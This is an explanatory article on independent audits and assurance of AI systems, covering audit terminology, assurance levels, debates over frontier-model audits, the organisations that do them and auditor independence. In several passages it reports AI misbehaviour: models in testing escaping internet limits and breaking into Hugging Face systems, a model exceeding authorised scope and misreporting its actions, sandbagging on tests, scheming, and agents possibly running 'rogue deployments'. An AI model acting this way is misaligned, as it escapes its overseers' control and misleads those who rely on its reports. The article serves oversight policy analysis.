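# Independent audits and assurance of AI systems in industry and the armed forces

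## What auditing and assurance mean

An independent audit of an AI system is a check by someone who neither built the system nor uses it. The auditor compares the system, or the organisation behind it, with a stated standard and reports a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Accountants have long done this for company accounts, and other professions do it for food, aircraft and information security, but AI auditing is still new. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, of which independent firms are a fairly small part. It acknowledges that the quality of what the market sells is unclear.

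Assurance is broader than auditing and covers all work that gives other people justified confidence that a claim about a system or an organisation is true. The British officials describe it as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems", and they accept that developers, firms that deploy AI and outsiders can all do it. An audit is one form of assurance. A company's own published safety tests are another, though readers have reason to trust them less.

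A company might say that the chatbot it sells refuses requests for help in making chemical weapons. A customer, an insurer or a minister might want to know whether that is true. Several kinds of check could help them, but people in the field often mix up the names.

### Evaluation, audit, inspection, certification, accreditation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Someone who sends the chatbot 1,000 requests about nerve agents and counts 990 refusals has done an evaluation. "Test" means much the same thing in this setting.

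An audit also needs requirements to judge against. The usual definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to write those requirements down before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor does not know what information to gather or whether 990 refusals out of 1,000 is a pass or a fail.

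Inspection means examining something and deciding whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, on professional judgement, to general ones. This definition is very close to that of an audit. In everyday use, the two differ mostly in the powers involved. People tend to say "inspection" when an official visits under a law, and "audit" when a firm works through evidence to an agreed plan.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that the object being assessed meets the requirements. If the company makes the same statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Such a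 certificate covers the company's management of its AI and can be issued without anyone testing the AI system itself.

Common usage is looser than this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any assessment, evaluation, audit or verification by outsiders. The industry uses the term more narrowly. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, testing safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff the internal team is short of. It excludes auditing and checks of legal compliance. So when a developer announces that a third party assessed its model, the outsider may have audited a claim or only helped with the testing.

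### First, second and third parties

The company that makes a chatbot is the first party. A bank that tests the chatbot before buying it is a second party, because it has an interest in using the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

Whether an audit counts as first-party depends more on who controls the work than on whose name is on the report. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who checks a company's chatbot on the company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. By that rule, much of the Frontier Model Forum's "extra hands" category is probably first-party work too, even when an outside firm does it.

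ISO/IEC class regulators that protect consumers as second parties, along with central government purchasing bodies, because they represent the interests of users, although most people would call a regulator a third party. A regulator can be free of a company's control without being neutral between the company and its customers. The glossary defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An auditor needs both, and can lose either one while keeping the other.

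### The four parts of an audit

Any audit has a claim, criteria to judge it by, evidence, and a reported conclusion. The fullest account of how they fit together comes from the accounting profession. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants worldwide. Its standard ISAE 3000 covers everything other than past financial information, such as greenhouse gas figures, internal controls, and compliance with a law. IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013) remains the text in force. IAASB (2026) has made narrow amendments on the use of outside experts, whom accountants will often need when they assess AI systems. The amendments apply to work that begins on or after 15 December 2026.

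The claim has to be specific. In the standard example, from Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI, nobody can audit the statement that a system is fair, but an auditor can check whether a hiring tool selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) applies ISAE 3000 to AI generally. The chatbot company's claim is also too vague to audit, because it doesn't state which requests count, which languages it covers, whether it still holds when a user disguises the request as fiction, or how many failures in 10,000 would make it false.

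Criteria are the benchmarks auditors use to answer such questions. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable (different auditors should get similar results), neutral and understandable. The choice of criteria can decide the outcome of an audit. For example, a chatbot that answers with a vague lecture on chemistry fails if the auditor accepts only outright refusals, but passes if the auditor accepts any reply without usable instructions.

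AI audits are weakest in their criteria. Accountants can usually rely on established criteria, issued by recognised bodies after public consultation, but most AI auditors have to write their own for each job, according to Brown, who points to the audits of large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The audit firms could assess processes, such as whether a platform had a procedure for managing risk. They had almost no criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm built its own from the law and its internal rules. Brown's firm had lobbied for the accountants' standard in those audits, which makes its praise for the framework less persuasive than the admission that the criteria were missing.

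Audit evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and collecting more of it may not make up for poor quality. An auditor's direct observations generally count for more than what staff report. An auditor who sends requests to the live chatbot therefore has better evidence than one who reads the company's slides about it.

The auditor gives the conclusion in a written report. The auditor may approve the claim, approve it with a stated exception, reject it, or decline to give a conclusion because the evidence was not available. If the company withholds evidence the auditor needs, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) does not allow the auditor to approve the claim without an exception.

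### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. They differ in engagement risk, the IAASB's term for the risk that the auditor approves a claim that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, but still enough for the conclusion to be meaningful to its readers.

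The wording of the report shows whether the auditor is giving reasonable or limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the company's statement about refusals is fairly stated in all material respects." With limited assurance, the auditor writes only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the statement is materially misstated. It is easy to misread the second wording as the first. How much a reader can rely on a limited assurance conclusion depends on how thoroughly the auditor checked, so the IAASB requires the report to summarise the procedures.

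For limited assurance of the chatbot, the auditor might interview the safety team, read its test results and repeat a small sample of the tests. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also confirm that the version tested is the version on sale, write requests that the company has not seen, and check that the company's process for catching failures works.

The IAASB's view is that auditors cannot ordinarily quantify either level of assurance. Limited assurance covers a wide range, from a little better than trivial to just short of reasonable. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, since auditors test samples and use judgement. Some rules prevent auditors from using limited assurance to get around problems. Both levels use the same tests for whether criteria are suitable and whether an error is big enough to matter, and an auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable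 assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. Brundage and colleagues have adapted the idea of assurance levels for frontier developers in four proposed AI Assurance Levels, the lowest of which they label "limited".

### Model, system and organisation

An auditor can examine a model, a system or an organisation. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The system is the product built around the model, including its standing instructions, input and output filters, memory, monitoring and any tools such as web search. The organisation is the company, including its staff, computers, decision procedures and all its other models and systems.

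An accurate audit finding about an AI model does not automatically apply to a system that uses it. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot's model refuses requests about nerve agents in ordinary conversation. The company then puts the same model inside an agent, a program that breaks a task into steps and uses tools to carry them out over a long period. Each step might look harmless alone, and the model may help with all of them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system by one of its parts. The same mistake can also make a system seem more dangerous than it is, since a model that readily gives dangerous answers in the laboratory may be low-risk in a product with strong controls.

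Suppose the auditor examines the full chatbot, including its filters, and passes it. The company may still run a version with fewer safeguards for its own researchers, or have adapted another version for a large customer. The model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) may also sit on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of the filters the auditor approved.

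A good audit result for an organisation also does not show how its products behave. A company with excellent procedures and paperwork can still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results, as Brown observes, and an audit of its management system will not catch that.

Brown thinks the most consequential questions concern particular systems in particular settings, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to put the company as a whole first. Much of the disagreement comes from having different readers of audit reports in mind. A bank choosing a chatbot needs to know about that chatbot, and a clean report on the developer's governance will not help it much. But an audit of one public product is of little use to a government worried about stolen model weights or unannounced internal models.

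### Four checks on one claim

The chatbot company could point to any of four checks in support of its claim about refusals, and they would establish quite different things.

| Check | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | The share of a given set of requests that one version refused, under the tester's settings | Whether that share is good enough, and what happens with other wordings, settings or versions |
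| Audit | Whether the claim, once made precise, holds up against stated criteria, with limited or reasonable assurance | Anything outside the agreed scope, and later changes to the product |
| Certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 | That the company has a conforming system for managing its AI | Whether the chatbot refuses anything at all |
| Regulator's inspection | Whether the company meets the legal duties that the regulator enforces | Whether the claim is true, unless the law requires such refusals or forbids false claims about them |

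The certificate is the most likely to mislead because it looks the most official. A certifier could in principle certify the refusals themselves, but only against a published standard for them, and Brown reports that safety criteria for generative systems are not yet standardised. Even then, the certificate would cover only its stated scope, the issuer could suspend or withdraw it, and ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any legal guarantee.

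A regulator's inspection has a narrower purpose than an audit but usually more legal force. Inspectors can often demand records that a company would not show to an auditor it had hired, and a failed inspection can lead to a fine or an order to withdraw the product. However, an inspector has nothing to enforce if no law covers chatbot refusals.

### The military buyer

An armed force that buys an AI system does not fit neatly into the three-party scheme, because it is the customer, the user and generally the tester as well. ISO/IEC's definition of a third party excludes anyone with an interest in using the object. The accountants' rule is stricter. Whoever gives the assurance cannot be responsible for the thing under examination, commission the work, or be an intended user of the report. Even a rigorous military test office belongs to the same state that will field the weapon. Forces that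 write or retrain the software themselves also become the first party. The IAASB does allow the responsible party and the report's readers to belong to one organisation, as when a supervisory board wants a check on the executives below it, and a defence ministry could arrange something similar. The ministry would still have to find a checker who is outside the chain of command and cleared to see the system.

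## The case for independent audits, and the objections to it

The case for auditing AI developers is much like the case for auditing company accounts. People outside the company have to rely on claims they cannot check, and the company gains if they believe it. Brundage and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument for frontier developers. It rests on five premises:

1. Developers know far more about their systems than the people who bear the risk.
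2. Developers have reasons to judge their own systems leniently.
3. Publishing everything is neither possible nor enough.
4. Competent outsiders can find out what matters.
5. What outsiders find changes what developers do.

If all five hold, audits should make AI systems safer and give buyers better reason to trust them. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that assess frontier models, so they have a stake in the conclusion. Few people dispute that developers know more than their customers, but there is much more doubt about whether audit findings change what developers do.

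### Developers know more than those who bear the risk

A thorough check of an AI system requires data, logs and access to the model, and frontier companies hold most of these. As a result, they largely decide what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025. Developers sometimes did not name the outside testers in the documents they published with a new model.

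A sceptic could reply that customers don't need to know how a model works, because a bank can try a chatbot on its own questions for a month and learn most of what it wants to know about quality. But such a trial is unlikely to reveal rare failures, or risks to people who never use the product. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an incident in which models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got around limits on internet access during internal testing and then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer could have found that risk by trying OpenAI's public products.

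Brundage and colleagues expect the gap in knowledge to grow. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, and may publish less about risks to avoid helping criminals. More capable models may also deliberately do badly on tests, which is hard to detect from their answers alone.

Developers may not understand their own systems very well either, as the paper acknowledges. This probably strengthens the case for audits, since even an honest company cannot disclose a danger it has not noticed.

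### Developers have reasons to be lenient

A frontier developer decides whether its own model is safe enough to release while it competes with rivals on capability and speed. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to test less or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They also mention groupthink, the tendency of people in close teams to keep their doubts to themselves.

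The paper's main example of the dangers of self-checking is the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the aircraft's certification, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Aviation as a whole has a strong safety record, which the paper credits to a mix of measures including advance approval of designs and mandatory incident reports, so the lesson is mostly about the danger of leaving the checks to the manufacturer.

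Defenders of internal testing can point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned staying within the scope the user had authorised, and the other reporting what the model had done during a task (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI had expected to use Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the decision was presumably expensive. The Frontier Model Forum likewise holds that outside assessment can complement internal teams, who know their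 systems deeply, but cannot replace them.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), a journalist at the AI newsletter Transformer credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. The cancellation is also weak evidence about OpenAI's internal checks, because the public hears about a launch that safety staff stopped but generally not about the launches where they objected and lost. It could mean that the checks work well, or that this model was too bad to overlook. An auditor with access to the test records of the models OpenAI did release could help determine which explanation is right.

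OpenAI's restraint also gives buyers no information about its competitors. Brundage and colleagues worry about adverse selection, in which careful developers spend more on safety while careless ones spend less and make the same claims. Buyers who can't tell the two apart have no reason to pay more for the careful developer's product.

Hiring an outsider may only move the conflict of interest to the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues use the case to warn against auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients, but conflicts of interest are still a problem in the profession. Different payment rules may help. In an experiment in Gujarat,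 India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the factories neither chose nor paid them.

### Publication and the risk of leaks

A developer could try to make audits unnecessary by publishing its test results, procedures and incident records. Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more than they do, but see limits. Some details would help attackers, and developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Published results also take expertise to interpret. A reader needs to know the exact conditions of a test, whether the result carries over to real use, and whether the company left out worse results.

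Another way to do without auditors is to let many people test the products. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that independent testers bring wider expertise than a company's own staff and can respond quickly to new problems. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, makes a similar case for reports from users, journalists and security researchers, some of whom will be doctors or lawyers. This is probably a good way to find flaws in public products, but it cannot reveal how well a company guards its model weights or what its unreleased models do. Independent researchers may also face legal claims for breach of copyright, contract or terms of service, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes in *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*.

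Showing auditors information that is too sensitive to publish also creates a risk. Companies already take this risk with financial auditors, potential buyers of the business and penetration testers (security specialists hired to break into computer systems). Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. For example, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI tool could summarise material that the company will not show to outsiders.

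These precedents answer most of the objection, though a leak from an AI developer could be worse than a leak from an ordinary company. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot undo the theft. But an auditor can test a model on the developer's own computers, so audits should rarely require copying the weights elsewhere. Records of weaknesses in the safeguards are harder to protect, because an auditor usually has to read them and will remember them.

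### Whether outsiders can find out what matters

Supporters of outside assessment have raised some of the strongest doubts about it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, considers it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends, and says there is little agreement on which risks matter most or how they might arise. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that the lack of technical standards makes it hard to compare assessors' results.

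Even so, outsiders have found problems that developers missed or left unfixed. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then addressed, according to Brundage and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies being tested, says that repeating a developer's tests often reveals errors in how the developer ran them. Scoring methods may be biased, and models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. The chatbot that refused 990 of 1,000 requests might refuse far fewer if an outsider reworded them.

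An assessor who wants to repeat a test may need almost the same version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules. Even then, the results will vary somewhat, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Reviewing the test's design on paper costs less but misses mistakes that show up only when someone runs the test.

Unlike an internal team, an outside auditor who works with several developers can compare their safeguards and pass on what works, so that companies don't each have to discover it alone.

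### Compliance reviews of safety frameworks

An independent reviewer could check whether a company is following its own safety framework, which is a narrower question than whether its model is safe. Many frontier developers have such a framework, a policy that sets out how they will manage severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a typical framework requires the company to test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, such as giving substantial help with weapons. If it has, the company must add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers the effects of such reviews.

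The reviewer might check whether the company ran the tests it had promised and put the required safeguards in place after a worrying result. GovAI's researchers think such reviews could make companies more likely to keep their commitments. The reviews could also reassure people inside and outside the company, who may otherwise struggle to tell whether it is following its framework. The paper lists information security risks, extra cost and damage to the company's reputation as drawbacks, and suggests that practices from other industries could partly reduce them.

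How much a compliance review achieves depends heavily on its design. The paper considers who should do the review, what information they may use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, when they do the work and how their findings should affect development and release. For each question, it gives a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. Two companies could therefore both announce that they had passed a compliance review even though one reviewer had done far more work than the other.

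A compliance review also cannot show that the framework is any good. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with four categories of risk. The policies fully covered information security but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A company could follow its framework fully and still ignore a serious risk that the framework omits. It could also word its commitments so vaguely that no reviewer could find a breach. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against the law and the industry's best practices as well as their own policies.

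### Narrow audits and false credibility

A weak audit may be worse than none if people trust it and drop other precautions. Accountants have long faced an "expectations gap", in which many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to run into the same problem.

CDT makes its support for third-party assessment conditional on eight factors that it considers necessary for such assessment to be effective. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda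 Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT is also concerned that industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

Evaluators have proposed their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers assessors who work inside a frontier company. It calls for evaluators that the company neither owns nor governs, that have no other significant business with it, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. It also asks companies to let in several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.

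Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that rules like these can lend credibility to assessments that do not deserve it. He examined the forum's separate standard on independence and found that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of not being invited back after a harsh report.

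Critics object that passing a narrow audit can mislead customers about a product. Supporters can answer that an honest auditor states in the report what the audit covered and how much confidence it gives. That helps an insurer or a regulator who reads the whole report, but most customers will see only that the product passed. The objection seems strongest where a law requires a narrow audit, since companies then have little reason to pay for a broader one.

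### Whether findings change what developers do

The best evidence on this premise is discouraging. It comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, is also an author of the Brundage paper, so he is hardly an opponent of outside scrutiny.

Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. They then looked at 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, and found no specific and proportionate response on the public record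 to 154 of them (86%).

A company's response counted only if it documented a specific step, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. A developer that fixed the problem quietly would count as having ignored it, so the true share of ignored findings is probably lower than 86%. A quiet fix is of little use for assurance, though, because outsiders cannot tell that it happened. Governments responded a little more often. 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

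Most of these reports were evaluations, and few of the evaluators would have had an agreed way to make a company respond. The Belfer Center researchers compared these evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make AI companies act more consistently on what outsiders find. Miranda Bogen, who founded CDT's AI Governance Lab and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, holds a similar view. Broadband Breakfast quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

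Customers could also push developers to act on audits. Brundage and colleagues expect good audit results to help developers win contracts, particularly from governments and regulated industries. A developer that ignores its auditor might still respond to losing a large contract. This seems plausible for companies that sell to banks and hospitals, but customer pressure gives a developer much less reason to fix problems in models that it uses only internally. Insurers could use audit results to price coverage for AI risks that some of them now refuse to insure. Brundage and colleagues also think developers that expect an audit may invest in better safeguards earlier. The Belfer study could not detect that effect because it counted only responses to published findings.

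### Government inspectors and liability law

If private auditors cannot make companies act, it might be better to rely on government inspectors, who have legal powers, or on courts, which can make a company pay for harm it has caused.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for leaving most of the auditing to private organisations. Governments, they say, have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists and adapt slowly to new kinds of models, and giving one institution most of the power over AI oversight would be risky in itself. They would still have governments set minimum standards for auditors' independence and competence, supervise the auditors and punish negligent work.

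Their own evidence weakens their doubts about government expertise, since their clearest examples of outsiders finding problems that developers then fixed come from the British and American government institutes. Those institutes show that governments can build the necessary expertise, at least on a small scale. Timing may be the harder problem, because laws can come too late to prevent a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs before sale only after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Voluntary audits can start without a new law, and could give a later inspectorate trained people and tested methods.

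An advantage of liability law is that nobody needs to decide in advance what to test. The threat of damages gives the developer, who knows the most, a reason to look for problems. But a court normally acts after someone has suffered harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company can pay. Victims also need evidence. NTIA's *Liability rules and standards* points out that audits and disclosures can make it easier to bring cases and help developers show that they followed defensible procedures.

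Audits could weaken liability if passing one gives a company legal protection. Some American proposals would give companies partial legal immunity if they prove that they follow safety standards, as Axios reported in *Bill spotlight*. Under such a law, an audit that missed a danger could leave victims worse off than no audit, because it would help the company avoid compensating them. Granting this immunity makes sense only if the standards are demanding and auditors are good at catching violations, and there is not yet evidence of either in AI auditing.

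### Costs for smaller firms

Audits cost money, and more thorough ones cost more. Repeating a full set of tests on a frontier model takes a lot of staff time and computing power, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small competitor. Broadband Breakfast reports that CDT has warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new ones. If audits are voluntary, companies that agree to them bear a cost that less careful rivals avoid.

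Brundage and colleagues limit the burden by covering only developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Most firms that only use someone else's model would be exempt. Small firms might save money by relying on a shared audit of the model instead of investigating it themselves. But Brundage and colleagues also count as a developer any company that significantly extends a frontier model's abilities, for instance by training it further or adding important new tools. That could include a start-up with a few dozen staff.

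The exemption does not help with audits of ordinary commercial products, where a law may place the duty on whoever uses the tool. An employer with 50 staff might have to pay for an audit of hiring software that it did not write and cannot change. A single audit commissioned by the vendor for all its customers would usually cost less, although how the tool treats applicants can also depend on how each employer sets it up.

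## Who audits AI, who pays, and what makes an auditor independent

A 2026 Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit each year. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) argues that the law calls for a profession that does not exist. There is no licence to audit frontier AI. Developers' outside checks come from a few research nonprofits, some consulting firms and a handful of government institutes, none of which is fully independent.

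### The organisations that assess AI

METR, a research nonprofit in California, is probably the best-known assessor of frontier models. It studies whether AI agents can work for long periods without supervision and whether they might escape human control. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude and described its work on them as informal pilots. Its access has grown since then. For a report covered in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people knowing.

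Other nonprofits have narrower specialities. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while pursuing another goal. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Transluce investigates incidents and builds tools for analysing how AI agents behave.

These groups have rare expertise but are small. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, according to SE Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, while Anthropic has thousands. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody on the audit team can check that part of the work. No nonprofit comes close to having such a team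 for a frontier developer.

METR seems to lack staff more than money. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The $71 million would pay for more than 100 AAL-1 audits if METR did nothing else and could find the staff.

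A small organisation that holds companies' secrets also becomes a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible computers for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

Consulting and accounting firms have many staff and long experience in documenting evidence, but much less in testing frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large firms could subcontract work to specialist organisations, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

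Large firms also tend to sell other services to the companies they check. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so Accenture earns money from the success of a company it evaluates. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions bar an embedded evaluator from having other significant business with the company, which would seem to exclude Accenture.

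Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can also draw on classified information about weapons, which private assessors rarely see. But their priorities can change with the government. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and shifted its mission toward national security and American competitiveness.

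Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop and promote standards for frontier auditing. AVERI does not conduct audits itself.

The wider assurance market, which mostly serves ordinary businesses, is much bigger. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government estimated that suppliers in the United Kingdom employed about 12,500 people and added roughly £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of these suppliers, about one in six, specialised in AI assurance.

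### What an auditor can depend on

An auditor who takes no money from a company can still lack independence from it. Independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, who decides what the auditor examines, and who can end the work. It also depends on the auditor's friendships and career plans.

Frontier developers generally choose their own assessors. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. Brundage and colleagues worry that developers will shop around for a favourable auditor, and want standard contract terms to make this harder.

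A company can fund an auditor indirectly. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept free access to models, including tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave about $400,000 in credits for METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The incident produced so much material that METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators used an OpenAI model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

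Transluce is more willing to take money from people in the industry, and discloses how much. In 2025, it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of it was donated without conditions. Transluce had no revenue from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had done no paid evaluations. It holds no shares in developers and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

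In other fields, independence rules often treat it as a concern when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Transluce's 32% is well above that, though the comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic as a company cannot withdraw the donations and its employees may disagree with its management. But many of those employees presumably own shares in Anthropic, so a damaging report could make them poorer.

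A company that controls the scope of an assessment can influence the result without changing any finding. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. It called the assessment preliminary and disclosed these limits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen an audit when they find something unexpected.

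Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to supervisors that regulators place in banks. The table compares METR's position with those of a bank supervisor and a financial auditor.

| | METR at Anthropic | Auditor of a listed US company | US bank supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects? | Anthropic | The audit committee of the company's board | The regulator |
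| Who pays? | METR's donors, with free tokens from AI companies | The company | The regulator, largely from fees on banks |
| Who sets the scope? | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Auditing standards and securities law | The regulator, under banking law |
| Who can end the work? | Anthropic, as SE Gyges points out | The company, which must announce the change | The regulator |

METR is in a weaker position than a financial auditor on nearly everything except pay, where its position is stronger. Like a bank supervisor, it has a desk inside the company it examines, but the two have little else in common.

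### The auditee-pays problem

When the auditee chooses and pays its auditor, a lenient report can be worth more to the auditor than an honest one. A simple inequality, offered here only as an illustration, shows when. Leniency pays if

V > p × F

where V is the value of the future business that an honest report would lose, p is the chance that someone catches the lenient auditor, and F is the penalty if they do.

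Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 for an AAL-1 audit and makes a profit of $150,000. It expects to do four more annual audits for the same developer, but only if this year's report is favourable. V, the profit from those four audits, is then $600,000. If the auditor has a 5% chance of being caught being lenient, and would then lose $5 million in fines and business from other clients, the expected penalty is $250,000. Because this is less than V, an auditor who cared only about money would be lenient.

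Any of three changes could make honesty the more profitable choice for the auditor. If a second team repeated one audit in five and always caught a false report, p would rise to at least 20% and the expected penalty to $1 million. A fine of more than $12 million would also be enough, even with p at the original 5%. Or someone other than the developer could choose the auditor, which would bring V close to zero, and then even a small chance of being caught would deter a false report.

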